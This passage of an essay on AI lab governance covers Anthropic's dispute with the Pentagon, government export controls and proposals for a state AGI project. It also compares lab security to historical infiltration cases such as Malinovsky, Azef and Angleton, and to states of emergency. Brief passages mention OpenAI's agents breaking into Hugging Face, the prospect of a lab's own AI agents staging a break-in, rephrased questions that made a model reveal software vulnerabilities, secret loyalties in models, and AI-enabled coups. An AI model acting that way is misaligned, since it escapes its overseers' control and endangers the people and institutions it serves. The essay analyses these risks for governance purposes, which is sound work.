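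On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The government's appeal in the California case was also still pending in October. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work done for it, but the much wider ban is void.

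### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that those decisions belong to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". This is close to Amodei's own complaint that nobody elected him. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive the way they can remove a president who misuses surveillance.

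In practice, too, an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the telephone. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms, but an exception that depends on a phone call would give the company a say during an attack.

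Thayer (2026), a lawyer who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The government's case is weakest in its reliance on the word "lawful". If Congress wrote the surveillance laws before a machine could read everything, a use can be legal because nobody had considered it. This is a good reason for Congress to act and a weaker one for a company to decide instead, though a supplier doesn't need public authority to refuse to sell something. Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the military of AI. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban.

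Thayer and Judge Lin agree that Anthropic could say no to the Pentagon and that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. They disagree about what else the government may do when a supplier refuses. If it can ruin a company for declining a contract, it can in effect force companies to accept contracts, a power Congress never voted on.

### The June export controls

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. A lab can't easily check the nationality of every customer, and many of its own engineers are foreign, so a ban on foreign nationals can force it to withdraw a model from everyone.

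According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), media reports traced the order to Amazon. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities, and the company took this to the White House. Some reports suggested that Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models would reveal them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal in any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were judging the danger.

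Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also sells rival models. Whatever its motives, the reports suggest that an investor without ordinary voting rights can still affect a lab's most important product by going to the government.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, officials eventually accepted Fable's release after long negotiations about its classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Leicht expects other developers to conclude that nobody should release a leading model without asking first.

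Many of these requests have no basis in law. Leicht reports that officials stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos for cyber defence, and told OpenAI to delay a series of models. Both companies complied, partly because they feared something worse. A later executive order lets the government see the most capable models before release and gives it four weeks to review them. The scheme is voluntary, but officials can delay a release by finishing their tests late. A lab could find that hard to challenge in court, because officials have not forbidden the release.

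### What made the refusal possible

The founders' special votes played no part in Anthropic's refusal in February, because the founders didn't have them yet. Judge Lin's account of the negotiations describes Amodei's emails, meetings and public statement, and mentions no vote by directors or shareholders. To refuse, Amodei needed the authority of a chief executive and a board that left him in the job.

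Founder votes could matter more next time. Anthropic told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Public shareholders facing such losses would have good reason to want a settlement, and the founders could now outvote them. However, the directors chosen by the Trust could still dismiss Amodei, and founder votes would not have put Fable back online.

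Courts did more, though unevenly. Judge Lin's first order came four weeks after the ban and removed its most damaging part, the threat to Anthropic's dealings with every military contractor. The Washington court gave no such relief. Anthropic got its model back in June by negotiating.

Anthropic had broad public support. The docket of the Washington case lists more than a dozen briefs for Anthropic at the main stage and one, Thayer's, for the government. The briefs for Anthropic came from groups including 149 former judges, former military leaders, civil liberties organisations, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic still lost that case. The support may have mattered more outside court, because the Pentagon's alternative was to buy from the companies whose employees were objecting.

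Anthropic also had bargaining power because the government wanted its model Mythos. In April, while the Pentagon was calling the company a security risk, Amodei held talks with White House officials about Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A lab with an ordinary product would have had less leverage. But the more useful a model is to the state, the more tempted officials are to take it by compulsion, as Hegseth had already threatened to do.

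A board might have been harder to press than Amodei. Hegseth gave him three days, and a threat of criminal consequences is especially frightening for a single named person. If dropping the limits had required the votes of four of seven directors, officials would have had to persuade four people, and Amodei could truthfully have said that he had no power to concede. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that lacking this power can make a negotiator harder to move.

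However, directors can also give way, by replacing the person who refuses a government's demand. Many have other interests that a government can threaten. Narasimhan's drug company, for example, needs approvals from American regulators. There is no sign that anyone pressed him, but a board gives an official looking for a weak point more people to choose from. Blacklisting also threatens every director at once. This is correlated compromise, so adding directors protects a lab much less from a government than from a briber.

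A lab could let its chief executive refuse a government demand alone, but require both the chief executive and a majority of the directors to agree before dropping a published limit. Officials would then have to persuade both, or get the board to replace the chief executive first, which would take time and be hard to hide. Amodei's refusal shows that one leader can resist this kind of pressure, but it is weak evidence that most would, since the Pentagon readily found other suppliers.

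### The case for one state-led project

If private labs can't hold off hostile states, one option is for the government to run the work itself. Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for this in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, published after he had left OpenAI. He predicted that AI would soon automate AI research and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive before the end of the decade. He thought a start-up couldn't protect such a system from foreign spies and shouldn't command it, and he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

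In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how such a project could succeed. They run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Since American agencies don't spy on American companies, China might know more about a lab's progress than the US government does.

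Some of the professionals interviewed described a scenario in which an American lab gets close to superintelligence and China steals what it needs to reproduce the work. Chinese agents could then quietly sabotage the lab while Chinese companies finish the work themselves. If that is a realistic danger, a lab that races ahead with poor security mostly helps its rival.

The evidence is hard to assess because the most alarming claims come from unnamed insiders. Some told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, but no public case so far confirms this. A former OpenAI researcher gave a more mundane explanation for weak security, which he stressed was a guess. He said a company falls behind if it slows down to protect itself, and expects only mild punishment if it doesn't. If he is right, binding security rules for every lab would deal with the problem without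 merging the labs.

Harris and Harris want something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group, including whoever runs the project, can use the technology unchecked. They also want a plan for sharing its benefits with ordinary Americans.

### A larger target

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Tom and Rose examine whether to merge the labs building AGI (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task). They accept that a merger would leave fewer security systems to defend and give the project access to the government's best protection. But how much an attacker can exploit also depends on the number of people and buildings, and a big enough project could have more of both than the separate labs had. It would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner.

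Merging AI labs can reduce the number of people able to leak secrets, but a foreign state may try harder to steal them. As a rough illustration, suppose three labs each let 50 people see their most valuable secrets, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is then 14%. If a merged project needs only 80 such people, the chance falls to 7.7%. But if a foreign state's efforts double each person's chance of leaking, the overall chance rises to 15%, and a single leak can now expose all three labs' secrets.

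The project could also inherit spies from the labs, because it would need to hire their researchers. Harris and Harris warn that data centres built from existing Chinese components could contain hidden means of sabotage. So a single project moves the infiltration threat to a larger target, and removes it only if security improves faster than attackers' efforts grow. Tom and Rose think security is more likely to outpace weaker attackers than China, which has the most to gain and the resources to keep trying.

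Their main objection to a single project is about power. Competing labs have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and a commercial reason to do it. With one project, fewer outsiders would be able to discover that someone had built a secret loyalty into its models. The project would also work more closely with the government, leaving the two less independent of each other. Competitors act as a check that a company can't abolish. The project's designers could add other checks, but these would be policies that its leaders could reverse.

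Tom and Rose guess that merging American AI labs into one project would do more harm than good, though they say they are very uncertain. They could be wrong if the government can secure one project but not several. A merger might slow the race with China, because a larger American lead would allow more caution, or speed it up by provoking China to merge its own labs.

### Safeguards, and security that spreads power

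Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a state project is a good idea and asks how to make one safer. The first of her seven safeguards would have technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

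Either staff or leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. Auditors would check how the project handled its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The other safeguards are a division to prepare for crises abroad, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on AI systems' authority over the project's research.

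Most of these measures would help more against accidents than against a president who wanted to misuse the project, since the fast warnings go to the White House. The main exception is the board, which could say no to the president. Tom and Rose ask what would make the project obey such a board once the project was powerful enough to ignore it, and they had seen no convincing answer. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a plan for responding to internal power grabs and stronger protection for whistleblowers, but both would depend on officials outside the project being willing to act.

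Leicht argues that tighter security does not require a single centre of control. He thinks governments will inevitably restrict the most capable AI, because the dangers are real and officials have strong incentives to act. Who gets the new powers is still undecided, and he would divide them between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside experts.

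Suppose officials want to know whether a new model can help people break into power stations. If only an intelligence agency tests it and the results are secret, nobody else can dispute a decision to block the model or reserve it for the state. The agency can argue that it should make the next decision too, since only it has the relevant knowledge. That argument fails if independent evaluators can run the same tests as well or better. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what went wrong.

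Leicht also suggests an investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes and can demand evidence but can't regulate. He wants Congress to pass even a modest law soon, because laws written in a panic tend to give the president more power. He admits that none of this would stop a government determined to take full control. These measures would make the next overreach somewhat less attractive. In the ordinary case, where officials are worried and lack expertise, that may be enough to keep them from taking over the work themselves.

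## What happened when other threatened organisations concentrated power

In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that an organisation under attack should rely on a few trusted people. The pamphlet was about how to organise Russia's Social Democrats, an illegal Marxist party. The Tsar's secret police, the Okhrana, paid informers inside such parties and sent their members to prison or Siberia. Some of Lenin's fellow socialists still wanted elected officers, regular reports and a broad membership, but he thought elections under such a regime were a "useless and harmful toy".

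### Lenin's argument and Luxemburg's reply

The socialist journal *Svoboda* had argued that the police could wipe out "a dozen wise men" in an instant, but that nobody could wreck an organisation that included the masses. Lenin replied that a dozen professionals trained to evade the police would be harder to catch than a hundred amateurs.

Lenin objected to elections because they need publicity. In Germany, where socialists worked in the open, party members could follow a politician's career in the newspapers and vote out anyone who did badly. A Russian revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine out of ten of the voters. He argued that elections would therefore give members little control, while the lists and reports they required would help the police make arrests. He called one proposal, a workers' fund with monthly accounts, a "paradise for the police". He worried more about mass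 arrests than about infiltration, but he expected the police to get into such a fund easily.

Lenin wanted to centralise only the secret work and to leave trade unions and reading circles as open as possible. This resembles a need-to-know restriction, except that his secret work included appointing the leaders of every district. He expected those at the centre to keep each other in check. Comrades who trusted each other completely would feel responsible to each other, he wrote, and real revolutionaries would "stop at nothing" to get rid of an unworthy member.

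The Polish-born socialist Rosa Luxemburg replied in 1904 with *Organizational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy*, after Lenin had defended a strong Central Committee in a second book. She treated police rule as a secondary problem, so she never really answered his point about security. Her main objection was that central committees are bad at learning. She argued that the movement's most important new tactics had come from strikes and demonstrations that no committee had planned, such as the St Petersburg general strike of 1896. Leaders tended to stick to what had worked before, and she thought more power would make them more conservative.

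She also rejected the idea that a committee could hold absolute power "provisionally", until ordinary members were ready to run the party. She argued that strict centralisation was the easiest way for ambitious intellectuals to take over a young movement. Habryka's story of the poisoned king makes a similar point about who inherits centralised power.

Lenin wrote an answer that September, also called *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, which was not published until 1930. He complained that Luxemburg had attacked views he didn't hold, and said he had mainly defended the rule that a party congress's decisions bind everyone until another congress changes them. But the rest of his answer supports her. Lenin's side had won the key votes at the 1903 congress. After he resigned from the party newspaper, his opponents regained their seats on its editorial board, whose members could appoint new ones.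 They then gained control of the party's council and its Central Committee. According to Lenin, those bodies dissolved local organisations for calling for a new congress. Lenin was not a neutral witness, but if he was right, his opponents had taken over the party's central bodies in about a year without any help from the police.

### The police agent on the Central Committee

Roman Malinovsky was a metalworker, a gifted speaker and a popular union organiser. He became a paid police informer after his arrest in Moscow in 1910. In January 1912 Lenin held a conference in Prague to set up a separate party for his faction, the Bolsheviks. Lenin had insisted on secrecy, but the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police, learned every detail. The delegates elected seven people to the new Central Committee, including Malinovsky.

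Later that year Malinovsky won a seat in the Duma, Russia's parliament. Badayev, another Bolshevik deputy, described in *The Bolsheviks in the Tsarist Duma* how the police helped Malinovsky. Candidates had to have worked at their factory for six months. When a foreman threatened to dismiss Malinovsky a few weeks before he reached six months, the police locked up the foreman until the election was over.

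Malinovsky's two posts gave him access to almost everything the Bolsheviks wanted to hide. He gave the police real names, addresses, the deputies' travel plans and lists of donors to the party newspaper, *Pravda*. Once he let the head of the police department copy the deputies' files. In February 1913 he helped Yakov Sverdlov, an escaped exile, escape the police over a wall, then telephoned them with the address of his next hiding place. He betrayed Stalin the same month. He also persuaded Lenin to make another police agent the editor of *Pravda*.

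Malinovsky could do this damage without winning a vote on the Central Committee, because one member was enough to leak its secrets. The police didn't need to outvote anyone on the biggest question of strategy either, which was whether the Social Democrats should reunite. They had told Malinovsky to prevent it, and Lenin wanted the split as much as they did.

Lenin relied on trust among comrades instead of elections, and that trust failed to expose Malinovsky. Julius Martov, leader of the rival Menshevik faction, accused Malinovsky of spying in January 1913, but Lenin refused to believe it. Spartacus Educational's *Roman Malinovsky* describes how a Bolshevik named Troyanovsky tried to find out who had betrayed his wife to the police. He wrote a letter threatening to settle accounts with the informer, and the police promptly released her after reading it. Troyanovsky and another Bolshevik,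 Nikolai Bukharin, asked the Central Committee to bring Malinovsky before a party court. Lenin refused on the committee's behalf and threatened to brand Bukharin a traitor.

In May 1914 a new police chief, who feared a scandal, made Malinovsky resign from the Duma and leave Russia. A Bolshevik commission looked into the rumours and accepted his explanation. In *The Liquidators and Malinovsky's Biography* (1914), Lenin accused rival socialists of slander over the affair. Investigators established the truth only after the revolution, from police files and the testimony of police chiefs. Malinovsky returned to Russia in 1918, and a revolutionary court had him shot.

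In *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920), Lenin admitted that hiding the party's leaders in secrecy had sometimes had "extremely dangerous consequences", the worst being infiltration by the police agent Malinovsky. He thought the party's open work had limited the harm, because Malinovsky had to help run legal newspapers and make revolutionary speeches to keep the Bolsheviks' confidence, and this won over tens of thousands of workers. Lenin had an obvious motive to play down his own mistake, but the Bolsheviks did survive and take power.

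Elections would not necessarily have kept Malinovsky out, since he won two. According to ericlee.info's *Roman Malinovsky*, he was not the only police agent near the top of the party. An elected committee might have contained just as many. The most damaging failure came later, when the person who had vouched for Malinovsky could also block the inquiry into him.

### The police agent who led the assassins

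The Socialist Revolutionaries, a rival party, had a small Combat Organisation that assassinated officials. It had its own money and planned its attacks without consulting the party's leaders, most of whom did not know what it was doing. Yevno Azef, an engineer who had been informing for the police since the 1890s, led it from about 1904.

Kronenhitter (1967) explains in *The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal, that only Azef knew what every team was planning. He could therefore choose which plots to betray and which to let succeed. In July 1904 his organisation killed Vyacheslav von Plehve, the interior minister whose own police were paying Azef. The next February it killed the Tsar's uncle. These successes made Azef the party's hero, so it was almost impossible to accuse him. The Okhrana had also relied too heavily on one trusted man.

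In 1905 an unknown woman delivered a letter naming two police spies, Azef and a man identified only as T. The party's leaders dismissed it as a police trick. Azef recognised T. as Tatarov, who was also a police agent, and pressed for an inquiry. Tatarov contradicted himself under questioning. The party later had him killed on Azef's motion, which rid Azef of a rival and made him look vigilant.

Vladimir Burtzev, who finally exposed Azef, was outside the inner circle. He was an elderly propagandist who edited a journal about the movement's history and kept files on its failures. He noticed that Azef was never present at an assassination attempt and always escaped when the police arrested his teams. A defector from the Okhrana then told Burtzev about an agent codenamed Raskin, who had been in a position to betray him. Among the few leaders who knew about the defector, only Azef had been in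 Warsaw at the right time.

When Burtzev accused Azef in 1908, the party put Burtzev on trial. One of the judges suggested he kill himself. Burtzev saved himself by revealing that Alexei Lopukhin, a former director of the police department, had confirmed Azef's role during a train journey. Kronenhitter presents this as a clever interview. *The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* finds serious reasons to believe that the revolutionaries coerced Lopukhin, and warns against relying on their version alone. In January 1909 most of the Central Committee voted to execute Azef, but a minority won a delay, and he escaped. The party never fully recovered from the shock.

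The Combat Organisation kept its secrets very well from its own party, but this did little to keep them from the police, because Azef, who controlled the secrets, was a police agent. The secrecy also meant that few honest members knew enough to notice the pattern in the organisation's failures. When Azef's deputy tried to persuade Burtzev that Azef was innocent, he told Burtzev about several operations in confidence, and the new details strengthened Burtzev's case.

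### A takeover that members voted down

The Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental organisations, had about 750,000 members in 2004. Members elected its 15 directors, five each year, and anyone who paid the dues early enough could vote. Some members wanted the club to campaign for lower immigration, arguing that population growth harms the environment. In a 1998 ballot, about 40% of voters sided with them, but the majority kept the club neutral.

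In 2004 three supporters of lower immigration stood for the Sierra Club's board, including Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Paul Watson, a director who supported them, had boasted that his allies held a third of the board and needed only three more seats to control it. Anti-immigration groups, some of them white nationalist, urged their followers to join the club and vote.

The club's defenders responded with publicity. Former presidents of the club signed warnings, and the civil rights lawyer Morris Dees ran only to draw attention to the danger and asked members not to vote for him. A record of more than 170,000 members voted, roughly 23% of the membership, compared with about 10% in an ordinary year. Each of the five winners received over 100,000 votes, while Lamm received about 13,000.

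The outsiders would have needed about 90,000 more votes to win. At $25 for each new membership, those votes would have cost more than $2 million and required a recruiting campaign too large to hide. Winning would have been much cheaper in a year with low turnout, because a large number of eligible voters protects an organisation only if enough of them vote. If only 60,000 people had voted, and 30,000 votes had been enough for a seat, an attacker starting with Lamm's 13,000 could have bought the rest for about $425,000.

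The election also met Lenin's condition, because the candidates were public figures with known opinions, so members could judge them, and the newcomers had to campaign in the open. But the contest wasn't entirely even. The three candidates sued, complaining that the leadership was using the club's resources against them, then dropped the case. They also denied being part of a takeover. Many long-standing members agreed with them about immigration, so it was unclear who counted as an outsider.

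### The damage done by looking for spies

The CIA published Kronenhitter's account of Burtzev while its own search for a traitor was under way. James Angleton ran the agency's counterintelligence staff, which protected it against foreign spies, from 1954 to 1974. He had good reason to worry, because his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, turned out to have been working for the Soviet Union.

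In December 1961 a Soviet intelligence officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected to the United States. He said there was a Soviet agent inside the CIA, and that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed him. Golitsyn's warning made his claims very hard to disprove, since any defector who contradicted him looked like a false one. When Yuri Nosenko defected in 1964 and contradicted him, the CIA's Soviet division imprisoned Nosenko without charge for more than three years. The agency later accepted that Nosenko was a genuine defector.

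Angleton's search for Soviet agents in the CIA put dozens of officers under suspicion and identified no agent among them. One of his own investigators eventually decided that Angleton himself was the most likely traitor. Peter Karlow lost his job partly because his surname began with K, as Golitsyn had said the traitor's did. The agency posted Paul Garbler, who had been its first station chief in Moscow, to Trinidad. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing the agency to compensate officers whose careers it had wrongly damaged. The search also hurt the CIA's main work, because officers who expected every new Soviet source to be a fake recruited fewer sources.

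Few people could challenge Angleton, because he controlled the files and the secrecy around them. CIA director William Colby forced him out in December 1974. Some former officers think the agency then became too relaxed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and escaped arrest for almost nine years. At least ten of the people he betrayed were executed.

Lenin and the Socialist Revolutionaries ignored true accusations, while Angleton pursued false ones. It is hard to avoid both mistakes. Suppose one in 20 senior people is an agent, and accusers name 60% of the agents and 10% of the loyal staff. Among 1,000 senior people, they would name 30 agents and 95 innocent people, so an accused person would have a 24% chance of being an agent. That is nearly five times the ordinary risk, which certainly justifies an investigation but not ruining someone's career,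 let alone executing them. In all three organisations, the people judging the accusations had a stake in the answer, because they had either promoted the suspect or built their reputation on the theory.

### Do threatened groups centralise by reflex?

A few spy cases can't show how organisations usually behave. In 1981 the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lloyd Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a general pattern they called threat rigidity. After reviewing earlier studies of individuals, groups and companies, they argued that people under threat take in less information, relying on fewer sources and on what they already believe, while leaders make more of the decisions and rules become stricter. In their account, the organisation then falls back on what it knows best.

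Staw, Sandelands and Dutton thought this response may work well when the threat is familiar, because the organisation does the usual thing quickly and with discipline. It goes wrong when the threat is new, because the organisation then needs unfamiliar information and is collecting less of it. AI labs face both familiar threats, such as laptop theft, and new ones, such as a break-in by hundreds of their own AI agents.

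Later tests supported the part about information better than the part about control. Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly (1985) studied teams of business students who ran simulated companies. Teams under greater threat used less information, but they didn't centralise their decisions. James Driskell and Eduardo Salas (1991) put people of different rank under stress and found that the senior ones became more willing to accept advice. A study of real companies by Prithviraj Chattopadhyay, William Glick and George Huber (2001) suggests that the kind of threat matters. Companies tended to turn inward when they were losing control over their affairs, and to make bolder moves outside the company when they risked losing money or customers.

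Infiltration is a loss of control, so those results suggest that a lab that discovers a spy might well turn inward. OpenAI's decision to speed up its secrecy rules after DeepSeek released a competing model would fit the pattern, although one company's choice proves little. Students in a simulation also differ from executives who fear a foreign intelligence service. Centralising may still be right, but if the reflex is real, leaders would probably feel a strong urge to centralise whether or not it would help, so the urge is poor evidence that they should.

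### States of emergency

Statistics on governments are better, because governments usually declare in public that they are taking special powers. A state of emergency lets a president or prime minister bypass some of the normal checks to deal with a war, a disaster or an uprising. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline while under a state of emergency.

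That is a relative increase. For illustration, if a democracy normally had a 4% chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 7%. At any baseline near 4%, most years under an emergency would still pass without a decline.

The finding also doesn't prove that emergency powers cause the harm. A civil conflict or an economic collapse could prompt a state of emergency and also weaken democracy on its own. Leaders who already want to escape their courts and parliaments may declare emergencies more readily than others. Lührmann and Rooney could adjust for measurable conditions, such as economic trouble, but hardly for a president's private intentions. Even so, if the leaders most eager for emergency powers are the most likely to misuse them, whoever decides whether to grant those powers has reason to be cautious when a leader requests them.

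### Whether leaders gave the powers back

Nobody can calculate a simple rate at which governments give back emergency powers, partly because they often end an emergency and keep its powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. It ended two years later, just after a new law had made versions of several emergency powers permanent. Whether France counts as having returned the powers therefore depends on whether one tracks states of emergency or police powers.

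Sunset clauses, which came up earlier in connection with founders' shares, are supposed to prevent this. They have worked unevenly:

| Special power | First time limit | Who could extend it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | Six months | Not the dictator | By tradition, dictators gave it up for about three centuries, until Sulla and Caesar took it without the limit |
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months | Parliament | Lasted in various versions until 2000, when a permanent law replaced it |
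| US national emergency over Iran, 1979 | One year | The president alone | Still in force in 2025 |
| Surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act, 2001 | Four years | Congress and the president | Congress made most of them permanent in 2006, but three lapsed in 2020 |

Expiry dates have done little to limit American states of emergency, because the president decides whether to renew them. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which each emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have kept renewing them, and about half of the roughly 90 emergencies declared under the Act were still in force in 2025. Most of them impose sanctions on foreigners and pose no great threat to American democracy.

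Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but since a Supreme Court decision in 1983 the president has been able to veto that vote. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him, so he kept his emergency powers.

The Patriot Act's sunset clauses had more effect because the surveillance powers ended unless Congress acted. The 2015 deadline gave critics a chance to bargain, and Congress stopped the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2020 the House, the Senate and the president couldn't agree on a renewal, so the last three powers lapsed. But Congress had made most of the original powers permanent at the first deadline, little more than four years after the attacks that prompted them. A sunset clause forces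 legislators to decide whether to keep a power, and they may keep it out of fear.

If an AI lab gave five people special authority for six months after discovering a spy, the result would probably depend on who could extend it. If the five could renew it themselves, they would be in much the same position as an American president. If a separate board had to vote to renew it, they would have to explain how they had used it. An attacker might wait for the authority to expire, but this is less of a worry with spies than with shareholders, because a spy doesn't need the lab's leaders to lose a vote.

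### How far the comparison goes

Lenin was writing about an illegal party, and most of the differences between that and an AI lab weaken his argument. A lab can publish its directors' names and records, and it can call the police when it finds a thief. Its members can hold elections without risking exile. His reasoning is a better case for guarding the lab's secrets than for restricting its votes. The CIA is a closer match, because it employs thousands of people, guards valuable secrets and faces real foreign spies. But Angleton's suspects had chosen a career in secrecy, whereas AI researchers can move to a competitor within weeks, and many might do so if their employer treated them as he treated Garbler.

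The resemblance to a state is weaker. A company's chief executive already has much of the authority that a president gains in an emergency, so it would be wrong to apply Lührmann and Rooney's 75% to a lab. Staff can also usually leave a badly run company more easily than citizens can leave a badly run country. But most of the people who could notice misconduct inside a lab work for its chief executive, whereas a democracy's courts, newspapers and opposition parties don't work for its president.

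Famous cases also give a distorted picture of the risks. People remember Azef because he reached the top and somebody exposed him, and historians know what Malinovsky did because a revolution opened the police files. A committee that kept every spy out would leave almost no record, and so would a club whose new majority had joined to take it over and never said so.

Historical cases can make centralising look more dangerous than it is, because historians may prefer stories about a traitor beside a powerful leader. Suppose 100 threatened organisations centralise and 100 don't, and spies reach the top of ten organisations in each group. If historians write about eight of the ten centralised organisations and only two of the others, centralising will look four times as dangerous even though it made no difference. The opposite error is also possible, since a leader with complete control can more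 easily hide an embarrassing discovery. Lührmann and Rooney avoided much of this problem by choosing their 60 democracies without regard to how the emergencies ended. Nobody has done the same for companies that centralised because they feared spies.

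## When the people in control are the danger

A leader can turn a lab against its purpose even if no spy, investor or government has captured them. Two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, made this point to a third, Elon Musk, in September 2017. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with fewer than a hundred staff, and its founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. They were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the money, and Musk wanted to control it.

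### The 2017 email

Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's lab DeepMind, might use AGI to set up a dictatorship. They shared his fear, so they thought it unwise to "create a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They did not accuse Musk of planning this, but they worried that he would keep control as the company got closer to building AGI, even though he had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI. OpenAI (2024) published the email while fighting Musk in court, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces nearly identical text from the court record.

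Some of Musk's reasons for wanting control would sound sensible at any start-up. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026), he told a jury in April 2026 that it made sense for him to have control at first because he was "providing almost all the money". He said his control would have shrunk as others invested. He also worried about infiltration, and in July 2017 he sent Sutskever and Brockman an article about China's plans for AI with the warning, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course, but he didn't say how putting one person in charge would help. Sam Altman, however, testified that Musk was generally unwilling to trust others with important decisions and had a rule of joining only ventures he controlled (Quartz, 2026).

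Musk's plan for the board would have made it hard to hold him to his promise of temporary control. Investors in a funding round that he expected to dominate would appoint four directors. Ordinary shareholders would elect three, initially Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. But adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven.

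Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract making his control temporary. When the other founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman had an interest in making Musk look bad because he was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit. A jury rejected the lawsuit later that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk had put the rule about new directors in writing, though, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on Altman's memory.

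Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had kept quiet about their concerns. They had been afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners, and the prospect of a financial return had made them careless about control. Musk answered nine minutes after they sent the email. He wrote that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He had every right to stop giving money, but colleagues who expect that kind of answer will raise fewer concerns.

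The email also questioned Altman's motives for caring so much about being chief executive. Sutskever was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and in 2026 he testified that he had gathered evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception by Altman. After keeping control from Musk, OpenAI had been left with a similar problem with Altman.

### Why protection also covers mistakes

Measures that protect leaders from attackers usually take a power away from other people, such as the power to dismiss a leader, see the work or refuse an order. Honest people lose that power along with the attackers. If shareholders can't remove a chief executive, she is protected from an activist shareholder who wants to sell a dangerous model, but also from investors who have learned that she hid a failed safety test. Emergency powers carry the same risk.

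An abusive leader will want to keep this protection, while a mistaken one may not realise that it is doing any harm.

Staff who disagree can still leave, and Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that this was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes this worry much further. Davidson and Hadshar also made the argument against merging America's AI labs. The report is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, which the systems of April 2025 could not do. It argues that such systems could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, and that heads of state, military officials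 and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do so.

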